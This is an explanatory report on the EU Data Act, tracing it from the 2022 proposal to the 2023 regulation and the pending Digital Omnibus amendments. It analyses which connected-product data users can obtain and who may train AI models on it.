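# The EU Data Act Proposal of 2022 and the Training of AI Models

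## What the Commission proposed in 2022 and what became of it

The Data Act is a European Union law on who may obtain and use the data that connected products generate. A connected product is a physical item that collects data on its use or surroundings and can transmit it, such as a car, a tractor or a thermostat. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the law on 23 February 2022. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which consists of member state governments, amended it and passed it in late 2023 as Regulation (EU) 2023/2854. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Its central rule gives anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product the right to get the product's data from the company that controls it, usually the manufacturer, and to have that company send the data to another firm.

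Much of the data that could train AI models to drive, move a robot arm or predict a breakdown is on manufacturers' servers. The Commission counted AI among the technologies whose full potential the EU had yet to harness. *The Data act* (Mandiega, 2022), a briefing for the Parliament's research service, gave training algorithms as an example of what businesses do with such data. The rules, however, came more from concerns about repair and other after-sale services.

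### The problem the Commission named

An EU law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give its reasons and guide its interpretation. Recital 19 of the European Commission's *harmonised rules on fair access to and use of data (Data Act)* (2022) states that manufacturers can often determine which data a product generates and how people can access it, "even though they have no legal right to the data". Manufacturers have this control because they design the product, choosing the sensors, deciding whether the readings stay in the machine or go to a server, and setting the format and the password.

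In the Commission's view, bargaining does not fix this where a few manufacturers supply a whole sector (recital 25). A buyer who dislikes the data terms has no real alternative, and an independent repairer who needs the readings is not a party to the sale. The customer then depends on the manufacturer's services for as long as the machine lasts.

Recital 5 of the proposal fits a little awkwardly with this. It based the rules on the control that the data holder, the company that has the data and must make it available, already "effectively enjoys, de facto or de jure" (in practice or by law). It added that the regulation would give that company no new right to use the data, but a law that attaches duties to existing control can seem to approve of that control. Parliament and the Council removed the phrase, and Recital 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023) keeps only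 the denial of any new right. In practice, this means a manufacturer needs a contract with the customer before it may use the non-personal data itself (Article 4(6) of the proposal, Article 4(13) of the final law). A term in the purchase agreement is enough, though, so the requirement is easy to meet.

The Commission's public consultation gave some evidence that others shared its complaint. It ran from 3 June to 3 September 2021 and drew 449 responses from 32 countries. 70% of stakeholders saw a fairness problem with data from connected products and thought manufacturers should not decide alone what happens to it. Among respondents who had difficulty sharing data between businesses, 69% cited technical obstacles such as formats and missing standards, 55% reported outright refusals, and 44% reported abuse of a contractual imbalance.

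These figures come from people who chose to answer, not from a representative sample of European business. Still, companies and business associations submitted 227 of the 449 responses, so the 70% is unlikely to be the view of consumers and officials alone. Firms were divided, since businesses that make machines and businesses that buy them have opposing interests here. On a related question, almost all public authorities wanted legislation on companies sharing data with government, compared with 38% of companies and business associations. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks impact assessments inside the Commission, received the one for this proposal twice and gave it a positive opinion with reservations in January 2022.

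### Why access rights and not ownership

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A log of engine temperatures is non-rival because the manufacturer's engineers, an independent mechanic and a university laboratory can all use it at the same time, whereas a litre of diesel can be burnt only once. Recital 1 of the proposal states more generally that people can reuse a dataset for any number of purposes without diminishing it.

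Data is non-rival, which matters for the choice of legal instrument. Two standard arguments for exclusive property are that it prevents overuse and that it gives the owner a reason to invest. The first does not apply to data, because restricting access only prevents uses that would have left the holder's data intact. The second still applies, since a company that must share its readings may spend less on sensors.

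An ownership right would also require deciding who the owner is. The Commission observed in recital 6 that data from a product comes from the actions of at least two parties, the one who designed it and the one who uses it. An exclusive right has to go to one of them and shut the other out, whereas both can have access. In its 2017 communication *Building a European Data Economy*, the Commission had raised the idea of a "data producer's right", something close to ownership of machine-generated data for the owner or long-term user of the device. By 2022 the Commission preferred a general scheme of rights to access and use.

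The proposal used limited measures to protect manufacturers' investment. A manufacturer could keep using the data with the customer's agreement and could ask the firms that received it for compensation. The proposal also banned using the data to develop a competing product.

Manufacturers can fairly object that data may be non-rival while the competitive advantage it brings is not. A record of how a robot arm fails is worth most to its maker while competitors lack it, and a competitor that gets a copy removes that advantage even though the maker still has the file. The final recital 6 no longer contains the word "non-rival" and refers instead to voluntary agreements and value creation by EU companies. This is probably only a change of emphasis, because the preference for access over exclusive rights survived almost word for word and recital 1 still describes data as endlessly reusable.

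### A farmer, a tractor maker and a repair firm

For example, a farmer buys a tractor that sends sensor readings of engine temperature, hydraulic pressure, speed and position to the maker's server. In the Act's terms, the farmer is the user, the maker is the data holder, and an independent repair firm to which the farmer wants to send the readings is a third party.

The farmer asks for the data, ideally through an account or app that grants the request automatically (recital 20). The manufacturer must provide it free of charge and, where applicable, continuously and in real time (Article 4(1)). The farmer can instead tell the manufacturer to send the data directly to the repair firm, at the same quality as the manufacturer's own copy (Article 5(1)). The manufacturer may charge the repair firm reasonable compensation, which cannot exceed the cost of providing the data if the firm is small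 or medium-sized. The repair firm may compete with the manufacturer's workshops but may not use the data to build a rival tractor.

The maker may not use the readings to derive insights that weaken the farmer's commercial position. The Commission's example, in recital 25, is a company that uses its knowledge of a farm's performance when negotiating to buy the harvest.

If a leasing company owns the tractor, both it and the farmer can be users. If a hired driver operates the tractor, some of the readings are personal data about the driver, and the farmer needs a legal basis for handling them under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. The third party can be a business, a research organisation or a non-profit body. It cannot be a gatekeeper, one of the very large platform companies that the Commission designates under the Digital Markets Act of 2022.

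If the repair firm wants to train a model that predicts when a hydraulic pump will fail, it needs records from many pumps, including a good number that broke. Under the Act, a farmer has to request each record the firm receives. The access right therefore gives a newcomer a lawful way to get the data, but the newcomer has to assemble a training set one customer at a time, while the maker already has data from its whole fleet.

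### The chapters of the proposal

The rules in this example come from Chapters II and III of the proposal. The final law kept all eleven chapters and the article numbers up to Article 22.

- **Chapter I (Articles 1–2):** scope and definitions.
- **Chapter II (Articles 3–7):** the duty to design products so that users can reach their data, the user's right of access, and the right to have the data sent to a third party. Micro and small manufacturers are exempt.
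- **Chapter III (Articles 8–12):** the terms on which a company must share data, including compensation and the settlement of disputes.
- **Chapter IV (Article 13):** protection of micro, small and medium-sized firms against unfair data terms that a contract partner imposes on them. The final law extends this to firms of any size.
- **Chapter V (Articles 14–22):** the power of public bodies to demand company data in cases of exceptional need, such as a flood or an epidemic.
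- **Chapter VI (Articles 23–26, now 23–31):** the right to switch between cloud providers.
- **Chapter VII (Article 27, now 32):** safeguards against unlawful access by foreign governments to non-personal data in EU clouds.
- **Chapter VIII (Articles 28–30, now 33–36):** technical standards that let data and services work together.
- **Chapter IX (Articles 31–34, now 37–42):** national enforcement, penalties and model contracts.
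- **Chapter X (Article 35, now 43):** a rule that stops companies from using the database right, which protects investment in assembling a database, to block access.
- **Chapter XI (Articles 36–42, now 44–50):** final provisions.

### Two kinds of training data

Training data is the set of examples used to fit a machine-learning model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. For a language model, the examples are text, much of it from the web, and the right answer at each point is the next fragment of the text, so nobody has to label the examples. Anyone with a crawler can gather public pages, subject to copyright and to what the sites allow.

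Sensor records are harder to obtain and harder to use. A driving model learns from camera and radar recordings paired with the driver's steering and braking. A robot model needs joint positions and forces, along with the commands the arm was following. A maintenance model learns from months of vibration and temperature readings, plus the date the part broke. Breakdowns are rare, so there are few informative examples, and readings without the repair history are of little use for predicting the next failure. Web crawlers cannot collect any of this data because it is generated inside a machine and, if it is sent anywhere, goes to the manufacturer.

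The Data Act concerns this second kind. Its final text covers readings such as temperature, pressure, flow rate, position, acceleration and speed, and requires the data holder to supply the context, such as time stamps, that makes them usable. It excludes content such as text, audio and video, so it doesn't help a company that wants to train a general language model on other people's writing.

### From proposal to law, and back to amendment

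Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on the Commission's draft, then negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues. Parliament voted on its position in March 2023. In an update that May, Mandiega listed the points still in dispute: which data the law would cover, how to protect trade secrets when companies had to share data, how to make the text consistent with the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, and the practical and financial details of switching cloud providers. The negotiators reached agreement in June 2023.

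The final act kept the user's right of access but changed its limits. According to the European Parliament's *Data Act* (2023), a summary of the final act, the law's scope depends more on the data that products collect than on the type of product, and a data holder may withhold or suspend the sharing of trade secrets when the recipient does not protect them as agreed. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 22 December 2023 and entered into force on 11 January 2024, but companies did not have to comply until 12 September 2025. The duty to design products for easy access to data (Article 3(1)) applies only to products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, so the maker of an older tractor must share the data it can readily obtain but need not redesign the machine.

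On 16 September 2025, four days after the Data Act began to apply, the Commission opened a call for evidence on simplifying the EU's digital rules, including those on data. On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, an omnibus being a single instrument that amends many laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the package consists of two proposals. The one on AI, which mainly postpones duties under the EU's AI Act, became law in July 2026. The one on data, privacy and cybersecurity has moved far more slowly. It would merge three other data laws into the Data Act, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains. It would also revise the Data Act's trade-secret rules and the GDPR's conditions for training AI on personal data.

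The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on the data proposal on 7 October 2026 but succeeded on 21 October, when the Council of the EU announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that between those dates the text gained stronger protection for trade secrets, one of Germany's red lines. Germany still voted against it, as did Austria and Estonia. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl (2026) attributes the German discontent partly to the lack of a prior impact assessment.

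Trilogues cannot start until Parliament also has a position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl gave February 2027 as the expected date for a position, which now looks optimistic. Parliament's negotiations have paused after a split inside its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, which wants the simplification to go further. Until Parliament and the Council agree on amendments, companies must follow the Data Act as it stood in 2023.

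## Which data the access right covers

The farmer from the earlier example can ask for the tractor's readings of engine temperature and hydraulic pressure. Whether the farmer can also ask for a wear score that the maker calculates from those readings depends on how the law separates recorded data from derived data, meaning information calculated or inferred from recorded data. The Commission drew that line in its 2022 proposal. Parliament and the Council then extended the right to more kinds of device and more processed data, but added a condition that the data must be reasonably easy for the company to obtain. For AI training, that condition may restrict access more than the line between recorded and derived data does.

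### The line in the 2022 proposal

Article 2 of the European Commission's proposal defined data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, including sound and video recordings. The right covered only products that were movable, could transmit their data over a public network, and were made primarily for something other than storing and processing data. The user could obtain the data generated by the use of the product, along with data from any related service, meaning a digital service the product needed to perform one of its functions. Recital 17 included data the user recorded on purpose, by-products such as diagnostics, and readings from when the machine was on standby or switched off.

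Recitals 14 and 17 excluded derived data. Users would get data in the form in which the product generates it, but not the results of "any software process that calculates derivative data", since intellectual property rights may protect such software. A literal reading would exclude almost all data. For example, a temperature sensor may put out a voltage, which a few lines of software convert to degrees. Because that conversion is a calculation, a manufacturer could have argued that it had to give its customers only the voltages. The Commission presumably did not intend this, since it wanted independent repairers to use the data, but the wording left the argument open.

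Recital 15 excluded devices whose main purpose is to display, play, record or transmit content. Its examples were personal computers, servers, tablets, smartphones, cameras, webcams, sound recording systems and text scanners, all of which need human input to produce texts, videos or games. Oddly, the right would therefore have covered motion sensor readings from a fitness band but not from a phone.

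### What the final law changed

In the text that the European Parliament and the Council adopted, Article 2(5) excludes only items whose primary function is to store, process or transmit data for someone other than the user, such as the servers a cloud company runs for its customers. A phone handles data for its user, so it is a connected product. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026, version 1.4), which the Commission calls neither authoritative nor its official position, lists smartphones and televisions as examples. Instead of the devices that the proposal excluded, Article 1(2)(a) excludes a kind of data, "content", whichever device records or plays it. A product also no longer has to be able to send data over a public network, so a machine whose data can be read only through a technician's cable now counts.

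Three new definitions replace the proposal's "data generated by the use" of a product:

- **Product data (Article 2(15)):** data from the use of a connected product that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable by the user, the data holder or a third party.
- **Related service data (Article 2(16)):** data that represents user actions, or events related to the product, and that arises while a provider supplies a related service.
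- **Readily available data (Article 2(17)):** product data and related service data that the data holder lawfully obtains, or can lawfully obtain, "without disproportionate effort going beyond a simple operation".

The duty to hand over data applies to readily available data. An oil-pressure reading that the tractor uploads every minute is product data, and a record that the farmer locked the engine with the maker's app is related service data.

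None of these definitions mentions derived data, but recital 15 excludes it. Under that recital, the law covers raw data and data that a company has pre-processed to make it understandable and usable, but not information that results from additional investment in "assigning values or insights from the data", particularly through proprietary, complex algorithms. The temperature in degrees is now clearly covered. The data holder does not have to spend heavily on cleaning the data, and it can agree with the user to share derived data.

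A court may have to decide whether the access right covers data such as a wear score that the maker calculates and shows in the farmer's app. The score arguably fits the wording of Article 2(15), since the maker designed it to be retrievable, and only the recital excludes it. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how much weight the recital carries on this point.

### How much processing makes data derived

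The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the line between data in scope and derived data, though it covers only cars and does not bind the Court. Its test depends more on the information a data point carries than on the effort behind it. Filtering, calibrating or converting a reading does not change its meaning, so the result stays in scope. An output is derived when it contains entirely new information and the processing involved a certain complexity or ingenuity.

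Simple arithmetic therefore never takes data out of scope, even when the result is something no sensor measured. For example, a car that burns 6 litres of fuel an hour at 80 km/h uses 7.5 litres per 100 km. The user is entitled to that figure because calculating it takes only a division and a multiplication.

The Commission's own examples sort as follows. LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures distances and records them as a cloud of points.

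| Subject | In scope | Derived, so out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Raw camera images, LiDAR point clouds, radar signals before object detection | Detected and classified objects, predicted trajectories |
| Driver | Steering angle, brake pressure, trip summaries | Driving scores and eco-scores |
| Position | Satellite position, including after correction against a map | Optimal routes and rerouting |
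| Engine | Engine speed, fuel level, fuel consumption | Results of algorithms that optimise efficiency and emissions |
| Faults and accidents | Fault codes, airbag activation | Analysis of crash severity |

The access right usually does not cover predictions, because they add uncertain new information to a description of the car's present state. The Commission adds a safeguard for cases where a machine-learning model replaces a sensor. If the model predicts the fuel level from driving style and trip history, the maker may withhold the prediction, but it must share the less accurate reading from the physical fuel gauge if that is readily available.

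Before this guidance appeared, PFA, the French car industry's umbrella body, noted in its *Data Act interpretation guide* (January 2025) that neither the industry nor the standards literature had a definition of inferred or derived data. But its list of pre-processed data resembles the Commission's later one, and both include tyre pressure normalised to a reference temperature, so the two bodies seem to agree on the basic readings.

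The dispute is more likely to be over sophisticated corrections. Under the car guidance, neither complexity nor the need to protect an investment affects whether data is pre-processed. The Commission's FAQ instead lists "substantial investments in cleaning and transforming the data" among the notions that help to separate derived data from the rest. A maker that spent years perfecting a noise filter will prefer the FAQ, and a repair firm will prefer the guidance. The guidance seems closer to the law's purpose, because recital 15 uses the phrase about cleaning only to limit the work a data holder must do for others.

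### Data the company can readily obtain

Recital 20 of the final law excludes data that the product is not designed to store or transmit outside the component that generates it, and imposes no duty to store more. The proposal contained no such explicit limit. Under the final law, a manufacturer can therefore narrow the access right through product design. If a tractor analyses vibration on board, deletes the vibration record and uploads only a wear score, a repair firm that wants to train its own model gets neither, because the right does not cover derived data such as the score and the record no longer exists.

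The Commission has tried to narrow this gap. According to *The Updated EU Data Act FAQs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the September 2025 version of the Commission's non-binding FAQ added guidance on edge processing, which means processing data on the device itself. Purely local processing creates no duty in principle. But if the product sends derived data to the maker, for example through a SIM card, the guidance is only that the maker "should consider" proportionate ways of also giving the user the raw data, such as a second data stream or temporary storage. The car guidance goes further. Data that the car could transmit but that the maker chooses not to collect may still be covered, depending on the cost and technical difficulty of collecting it. The access right does not cover data that the car deletes immediately after processing and that nobody can reach.

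A manufacturer that keeps raw data on its devices can't use that data to train its own models centrally. To do so it has to upload the data, which makes it readily available to customers too. The main way to avoid the upload is federated learning, in which each device adjusts a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the parameter changes. Recital 8 encourages methods that bring the algorithm to the data, as a privacy measure. A manufacturer that adopts one for good privacy reasons also keeps the raw data out of competitors' reach.

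In its FAQ, the Commission takes the view that the right covers only data generated after the law began to apply on 12 September 2025, though it acknowledges that the definition of readily available data contains no time limit. On that view, by December 2026 a user could request less than fifteen months of records, while the manufacturer may have a decade of them. This is a serious handicap for anyone training a model on rare breakdowns. The buyer of a second-hand machine may be able to get data from previous owners' use, subject to those owners' rights, but the data holder may delete old records under a reasonable retention policy.

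The user's right also covers data the machine generates outside the EU, if a company first sold the machine on the EU market.

### What a training set can draw on

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the model should give. The access right usually covers the input, but whether it covers the label depends on where the label comes from.

A driving model is trained on camera images, with the driver's steering as the label. Both are raw data, so a user can obtain them. For a maintenance model, the vibration readings are raw data and the fault code that followed is pre-processed data. A user can obtain both, but not the workshop's record of which part had failed, because the machine did not generate it. For a model that finds cyclists in images, the labels are boxes around each cyclist, drawn by annotators or by the maker's software. These boxes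 are a clear case of investment in assigning insights to data, so a newcomer gets the images without them and has to pay for its own annotation or run its own detector.

Recital 15 gives sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, as its example of derived data. The access right excludes a car's fused picture of the road, with each vehicle's position and speed, but covers the separate camera, radar and LiDAR recordings. The recital does not mention embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or a signal. They are probably excluded too, because a proprietary network calculates them and they describe the input in terms that only that network defines. A recipient that has the raw signal loses little, because it can calculate embeddings with its own network.

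There is a reasonable case for excluding labels and model outputs. A competitor that collected the maker's object detections from thousands of customers could train a model to reproduce them and gain most of the benefit of the maker's annotation work. The case against is that customers' driving produced the material for that work, and that the excluded data is often the expensive part. The Commission answers in its FAQ that users have a right to what they helped to generate, while those who turn it into insights need a reason to invest. That answer works tolerably well if the raw data is kept, but if the device deletes it, the exclusion protects the maker's monopoly on the information as well as its investment.

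Trained weights, the parameters of a finished model, are even further outside the right, because a company fits them to records from many users and no single user's machine generated them. The Malta-based lawyer Ian Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, a 2026 post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, argues that the Act gives no access to training data, model weights or model outputs "as such", and treats recital 15 as part of the law's outer limit. The words "as such" matter because they do not exclude the raw data in a training set. If a car maker's training set includes forty hours of footage from one customer's car, the customer cannot demand the training set, with its selection and annotations, but training on the raw footage does not remove that footage from the law's scope. The car guidance confirms that data fed into an innovative process generally stays in scope.

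The maker also cannot avoid the access right by anonymising the footage first. In the FAQ, the Commission explains that anonymisation does not turn raw data into derived data, and that users should have a reasonable chance to get a copy beforehand. It adds that data stays readily available if the company can link it back to the product without substantial cost.

Gauci expects the Digital Omnibus, the pending package of amendments, to tighten this boundary by strengthening the grounds for refusing to disclose trade secrets. It would not redefine the data in scope. The law firm Kennedys finds in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal does not appear to reopen the core access rules for connected products and related services. The changes described in Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* cover areas including cloud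 contracts, trade secrets and requests from public bodies.

### Camera footage and phone photos

According to the European Commission's FAQ, whether a car camera's video counts as content depends on what the images are for. Content is similar to copyrightable material, in that it results from a creative process and is typically meant for people to enjoy. A camera that supports emergency braking, or one on a farm machine that assesses plant health and recommends fertiliser, acts as a sensor. Its images are not meant for human viewing and have no creative element, so they should be in scope. The main obstacle for a third party is that a car may process most of its footage on board and delete it. But if the maker uploads clips for its own purposes, for instance whenever the emergency brake fires, those clips are readily available to it.

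A dashboard camera that the driver installs to record accidents is harder to classify. The recording is not creative, but it is made for people to watch.

Photos on a phone are content, so the Act does not require the phone maker to supply them. This matters little to users, who can normally copy their photos and give them to anyone. It is less clear whether the Act covers data about a photo. In its FAQ, the Commission expects the data holder of a digital camera to share timestamps, location, light levels, battery levels and event logs. But Recital 16 also excludes the data that a product generates "when the user records, transmits, displays or plays content", which on its face includes the time and place of a photograph. A manufacturer who objected to sharing the time and place would therefore have a decent argument.

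The 2022 proposal excluded phones entirely, but the final law covers a phone's motion sensor readings if they reach a data holder. If the readings never leave the phone and the manufacturer cannot access them, there is no data holder from whom the user can request them.

### Heart rate and "fitness age"

A smartwatch estimates heart rate by shining light into the skin and counting the pulses in the light that comes back. Under recital 17 of the proposal, a maker could have withheld the heart rate by calling it a calculation from the light signal. Under recital 15 of the final law, the heart rate is pre-processed data, which the access right covers, because it is a measurement of a physical quantity in usable form.

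The maker's best counter-argument is that an accurate reading during a run requires complex software to remove the effect of arm movement. Under the reasoning of the car guidance, that complexity does not make heart rate derived data, because the output is still the wearer's pulse. This is a strong argument, but it is an argument by analogy, since the Commission warns against automatically applying the car guidance to other industries.

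The watch calculates a "fitness age" by comparing the wearer's heart rate, activity and other details with a statistical model of the population and finding the age at which such values would be typical. No sensor measures fitness age, and it resembles the driving scores that the Commission places outside the law. A company that wants to train a rival fitness model can get the pulse records through the users but has to find its own measure of fitness to train against. The raw light signal would be more useful to the company than the pulse records, but only if the watch transmits that signal.

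### Speech to a heater and a chatbot in a car

Recital 22 of the 2022 proposal extended the access right to data from virtual assistants, including data recorded before the wake word that activates them, but only if the data came from the interaction between the user and the product. The wake-word clause was puzzling because people are seldom addressing the product before they say the wake word. The final law keeps the rule in Article 1(4) and recital 23 but drops that clause. If someone tells a smart speaker to set the heating to 21 degrees, the right covers data from that request, even if different companies make the heating and the assistant. It does not cover data from a question to the same speaker about the capital of Peru.

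Neither text specifies the form in which the user gets this data. The log entry that someone set the heater to 21 degrees clearly qualifies because it records a user's action. The sound recording probably does too if the company keeps it, because recital 15 lists audio among the quantities a sensor can measure and an instruction to a heater is hardly a creative work. The transcript is doubtful because a complex speech-recognition model produced it, although it contains the same words as the recording.

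Under the Commission's FAQ, a chatbot in a car must meet two conditions to count as a related service: data must flow both ways between product and provider, and the service must affect how the product works. A chatbot that opens windows, adjusts the climate control or sends the car to a charging point meets both, but one that only answers questions through the car's speakers does not. Gauci similarly argues that the Act applies according to what a system does, regardless of whether its seller calls it AI. A language model built into a vehicle behaves like a related service or a virtual assistant, and its provider may become a data holder.

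The user can then request the record of commands to the car and the car's responses. A conversation about a novel during the same journey is unrelated to the vehicle, so the right does not cover it. The chatbot's replies are the output of a proprietary model, and for the reasons above the right does not cover the model's weights. Developers who sell access to language models face other duties under the Act's rules on cloud services.

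### Which models could gain data

The access right is most useful for training models whose inputs are sensor readings and whose targets are readings or recorded actions, when the manufacturer already collects both. Predictive maintenance is a good example, since pressures, temperatures and fault codes are all in scope and manufacturers often collect them remotely. Models that control heating or forecast how a battery will age are also good candidates. For models that assess crops, the right covers images from machine-mounted cameras, but someone must still label the diseased plants.

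The law covers both the video from a car and the driver's responses, which could in principle be very useful for training driving models. However, developers will get only the part of the video that leaves the car. Similarly, a factory can obtain the measured positions and forces of its robot arms, but the commands that the robot's planning software calculates may be excluded as derived data, as a car's lane-keeping commands are in the Commission's guidance. A developer can partly work around this by training on the movements the arm made.

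For speech models, the access right provides a narrow range of household and in-car voice commands, which are useful for training a small assistant to operate appliances but of little use for general conversation. Wearable data suits models that detect changes in a person's pulse or activity, though most of it is personal data and needs a separate legal basis.

The access right provides little training data for general language models, because the content exception excludes the text they mainly train on, even when it passes through a phone or television. The same applies to models that generate pictures, films or music. But a developer adapting a language model to diagnose machinery could use fault codes and sensor logs that machine owners request.

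## Who may train a model on the data, and under what limits

A company that can obtain a tractor's readings still needs the right to train a model on them, and the Data Act treats the manufacturer, the user and a third party differently. The relevant articles regulate the "use" and "processing" of data without mentioning training, but the definition of processing covers any operation performed on data, so it includes fitting a model to sensor records.

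### The manufacturer needs the user's agreement

The Commission's 2022 proposal already required a manufacturer to have a contract with the user before using non-personal data (Article 4(6), now Article 4(13)). The requirement applies to every use, so a tractor maker needs the farmer's agreement before it trains its own models on hydraulic pressure readings. For personal data, the maker needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

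The farmer usually gives this agreement in the small print on the day of purchase. Under recital 25 of the final law, the term should be transparent about the purposes for which the data will be used. The recital's examples include improving the product and developing new products or services, and training a model fits both. The prospective data holder must also tell the customer beforehand whether it expects to use the data and for what (Article 3(2)(d) of the proposal, Article 3(3)(c) of the final law). A maker that writes "improving your tractor's performance" and later uses the readings for a general farming model that it sells to other companies has a weaker case, because changing the contract requires the user's informed agreement.

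The requirement matters most where no contract exists. For example, someone who buys a second-hand tractor may never have agreed to anything with its maker. The maker then may not train on the tractor's non-personal readings until the new owner accepts the maker's terms, even though the readings keep arriving on its server.

Farmers who dislike the terms have little protection. Under Article 13, a term that one business imposes on another is not binding if it is unfair, and the law presumes a term is unfair if it permits data use that significantly harms the other side's legitimate interests. But a term counts as imposed only if the other side tried to negotiate it and failed, and few farmers will try to negotiate the data clause in a tractor maker's standard contract.

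Two limits apply even when the farmer has agreed. The first is that the maker may not derive insights that could undermine the farmer's position in the market. Besides the harvest negotiations mentioned earlier, recital 27 gives the example of adding farm data to crop-yield databases for the coming season, which could hurt farmers indirectly. A model that forecasts regional yields from thousands of combine harvesters would do much the same thing if the maker sold it to grain traders, while a model that predicts pump failures would not.

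Parliament and the Council added the other limit in Article 4(14). A data holder may give non-personal product data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user. A tractor maker therefore cannot simply license the raw records from its tractors to an AI developer. But Recital 25 lets it supply derived data with the user's agreement, as long as the recipient cannot identify or recover the original readings. A trained model probably meets that condition unless it has memorised some of its training examples, which is a risk with rare events such as breakdowns. In practice, the strictness of Article 4(14) will depend on the contracts, since a maker could add a term that it will supply data to others and then claim to be fulfilling the contract.

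### Austria's request for easier AI training

Austria wants to loosen these rules. On 24 September 2026 it sent its EU partners a paper, "Food for Thought on Simplification of the Digital Regulatory Framework". According to the government's announcement, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (APA-OTS, 2026), the paper called for targeted relief so that manufacturers can use non-personal product data to develop, train, test and validate AI and to improve products. Technical and organisational safeguards would apply, and rights in personal data, trade secrets and intellectual property would remain.

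The announcement does not specify a mechanism. The obvious candidate is an exception to the contract requirement in Article 4(13), the main rule that stops a manufacturer from using such data. There is a decent case for an exception, because the requirement is a formality where a contract exists, but without one, as with many second-hand machines, it can prevent the only company that has useful records of old and failing parts from using them.

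The argument against an exception for all AI development is that users have a say over the manufacturer's use of non-personal data only through the contract. Recital 25 allows business users to restrict that use. The exception would remove this power and come close to giving manufacturers a right that the Commission and the legislators both refused to grant them, the right to use the data. It would also widen the manufacturer's lead over newcomers, who would still need a request from every farmer. A narrower exception, for models that detect faults in the same type of machine, would harm users much less.

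The Council of the EU probably did not adopt the request in the position it announced on 21 October 2026, though the evidence is indirect. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes changes on AI training that concern personal data, but mentions nothing on non-personal product data. In a working note from the summer, the Council presidency had limited its further changes to the Data Act to trade secrets. Austria had rejected the compromise text two weeks before the vote and then voted against the final position. Greenberg Traurig finds that the Commission's original Omnibus proposal also left several of the Data Act's uncertainties unaddressed, although businesses had asked for changes or clarification.

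### What the user may build

The user has much more freedom and may use the data for any lawful purpose (recital 28 of the proposal, recital 30 of the final law). A large farming company can train a maintenance model on data from its own fleet and sell the model to its neighbours, or sell the non-personal readings to a developer.

Article 4(4) of the proposal made one exception, barring the user from using requested data to develop a product that competes with the one that generated the data. Article 4(10) of the final law keeps this ban and also bars the user from sharing the data with a third party for that purpose or using it to derive insights about the maker's economic situation, assets or production methods.

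Makers might try to stretch the ban on insights into production methods to cover fault prediction. But a model that learns that a pump tends to fail after 4,000 hours has learned how the pump behaves in the field rather than how the factory makes it. Inferring from a cluster of failures that the maker had switched to a cheaper supplier would come much closer to the ban. Under Recital 32, lawful uses may include reverse engineering, for example to repair a machine or prolong its life, which supports a narrow reading of the ban.

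Recital 25 also allows a business user to accept proportionate compensation for waiving the right to use or share the data. This fits poorly with Article 7(2), under which a contract term that reduces the user's rights to the user's detriment is not binding. A court might reconcile the two by finding that a fairly paid waiver does not harm the user. If so, a manufacturer could pay its largest customers to keep their data out of a newcomer's training set.

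### Third parties and the agreed purpose

A third party may process the data only for the purposes and under the conditions it has agreed with the user (Article 6(1) in both texts). This is the most important limit for a developer, because providing the service a customer requests and training the model behind it are different uses. A repair firm that has agreed to monitor one farmer's tractor does not clearly have permission to train a model for all its other customers. Under Recital 38 of the final law, third parties should also access only the data they need for the service the user requested. The developer can address this by naming training, and the products that will use the model, in its agreement with the user. Recital 39 supports such a term because it allows third parties to use the data to develop new and innovative products and services.

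The proposal was stricter about passing the data on. Article 6(2)(c) barred the third party from giving the data to anyone else "in raw, aggregated or derived form", unless the service the user had requested required it. A manufacturer could have argued that a trained model is derived data and that the developer therefore could not license it to anyone. The European Parliament and the Council deleted the quoted phrase. Their version allows onward sharing under a contract with the user, provided the new recipient protects any trade secrets. Gatekeepers remain excluded. Recital 33 also describes intermediaries that combine access from many users to make machine learning easier, as long as each user still decides whether to take part and on what terms.

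The limits on a developer may also depend on how it receives the data. Article 6 applies to data that a third party receives directly from the manufacturer at the user's request under Article 5. If the farmer instead downloads the records under Article 4 and emails them to a developer, the purpose limit and the deletion duty do not apply on a literal reading. The developer is then bound only by its contract with the farmer, and it pays the manufacturer nothing. A court could well reject this reading, because recital 37 justifies the purpose limit as protecting users from exploitation, and users need that protection on either route. Manual downloads are also impractical for a continuous feed from thousands of machines, though they would work for a one-off historical dataset.

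### What the recipient pays

The user pays nothing, but the manufacturer may charge a business that receives data directly. Article 8 requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The manufacturer must give comparable recipients, including its own affiliates, comparable treatment, so a tractor maker may not give its analytics subsidiary better terms than an independent competitor. If a recipient suspects discrimination, the final law requires the data holder to supply information showing there was none.

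The final version of Article 9 allows the price to include a margin, and it extends the cost limit for small and medium-sized firms to non-profit research organisations. That limit covers the costs of formatting, transmitting and storing the data, but not the cost of collecting it.

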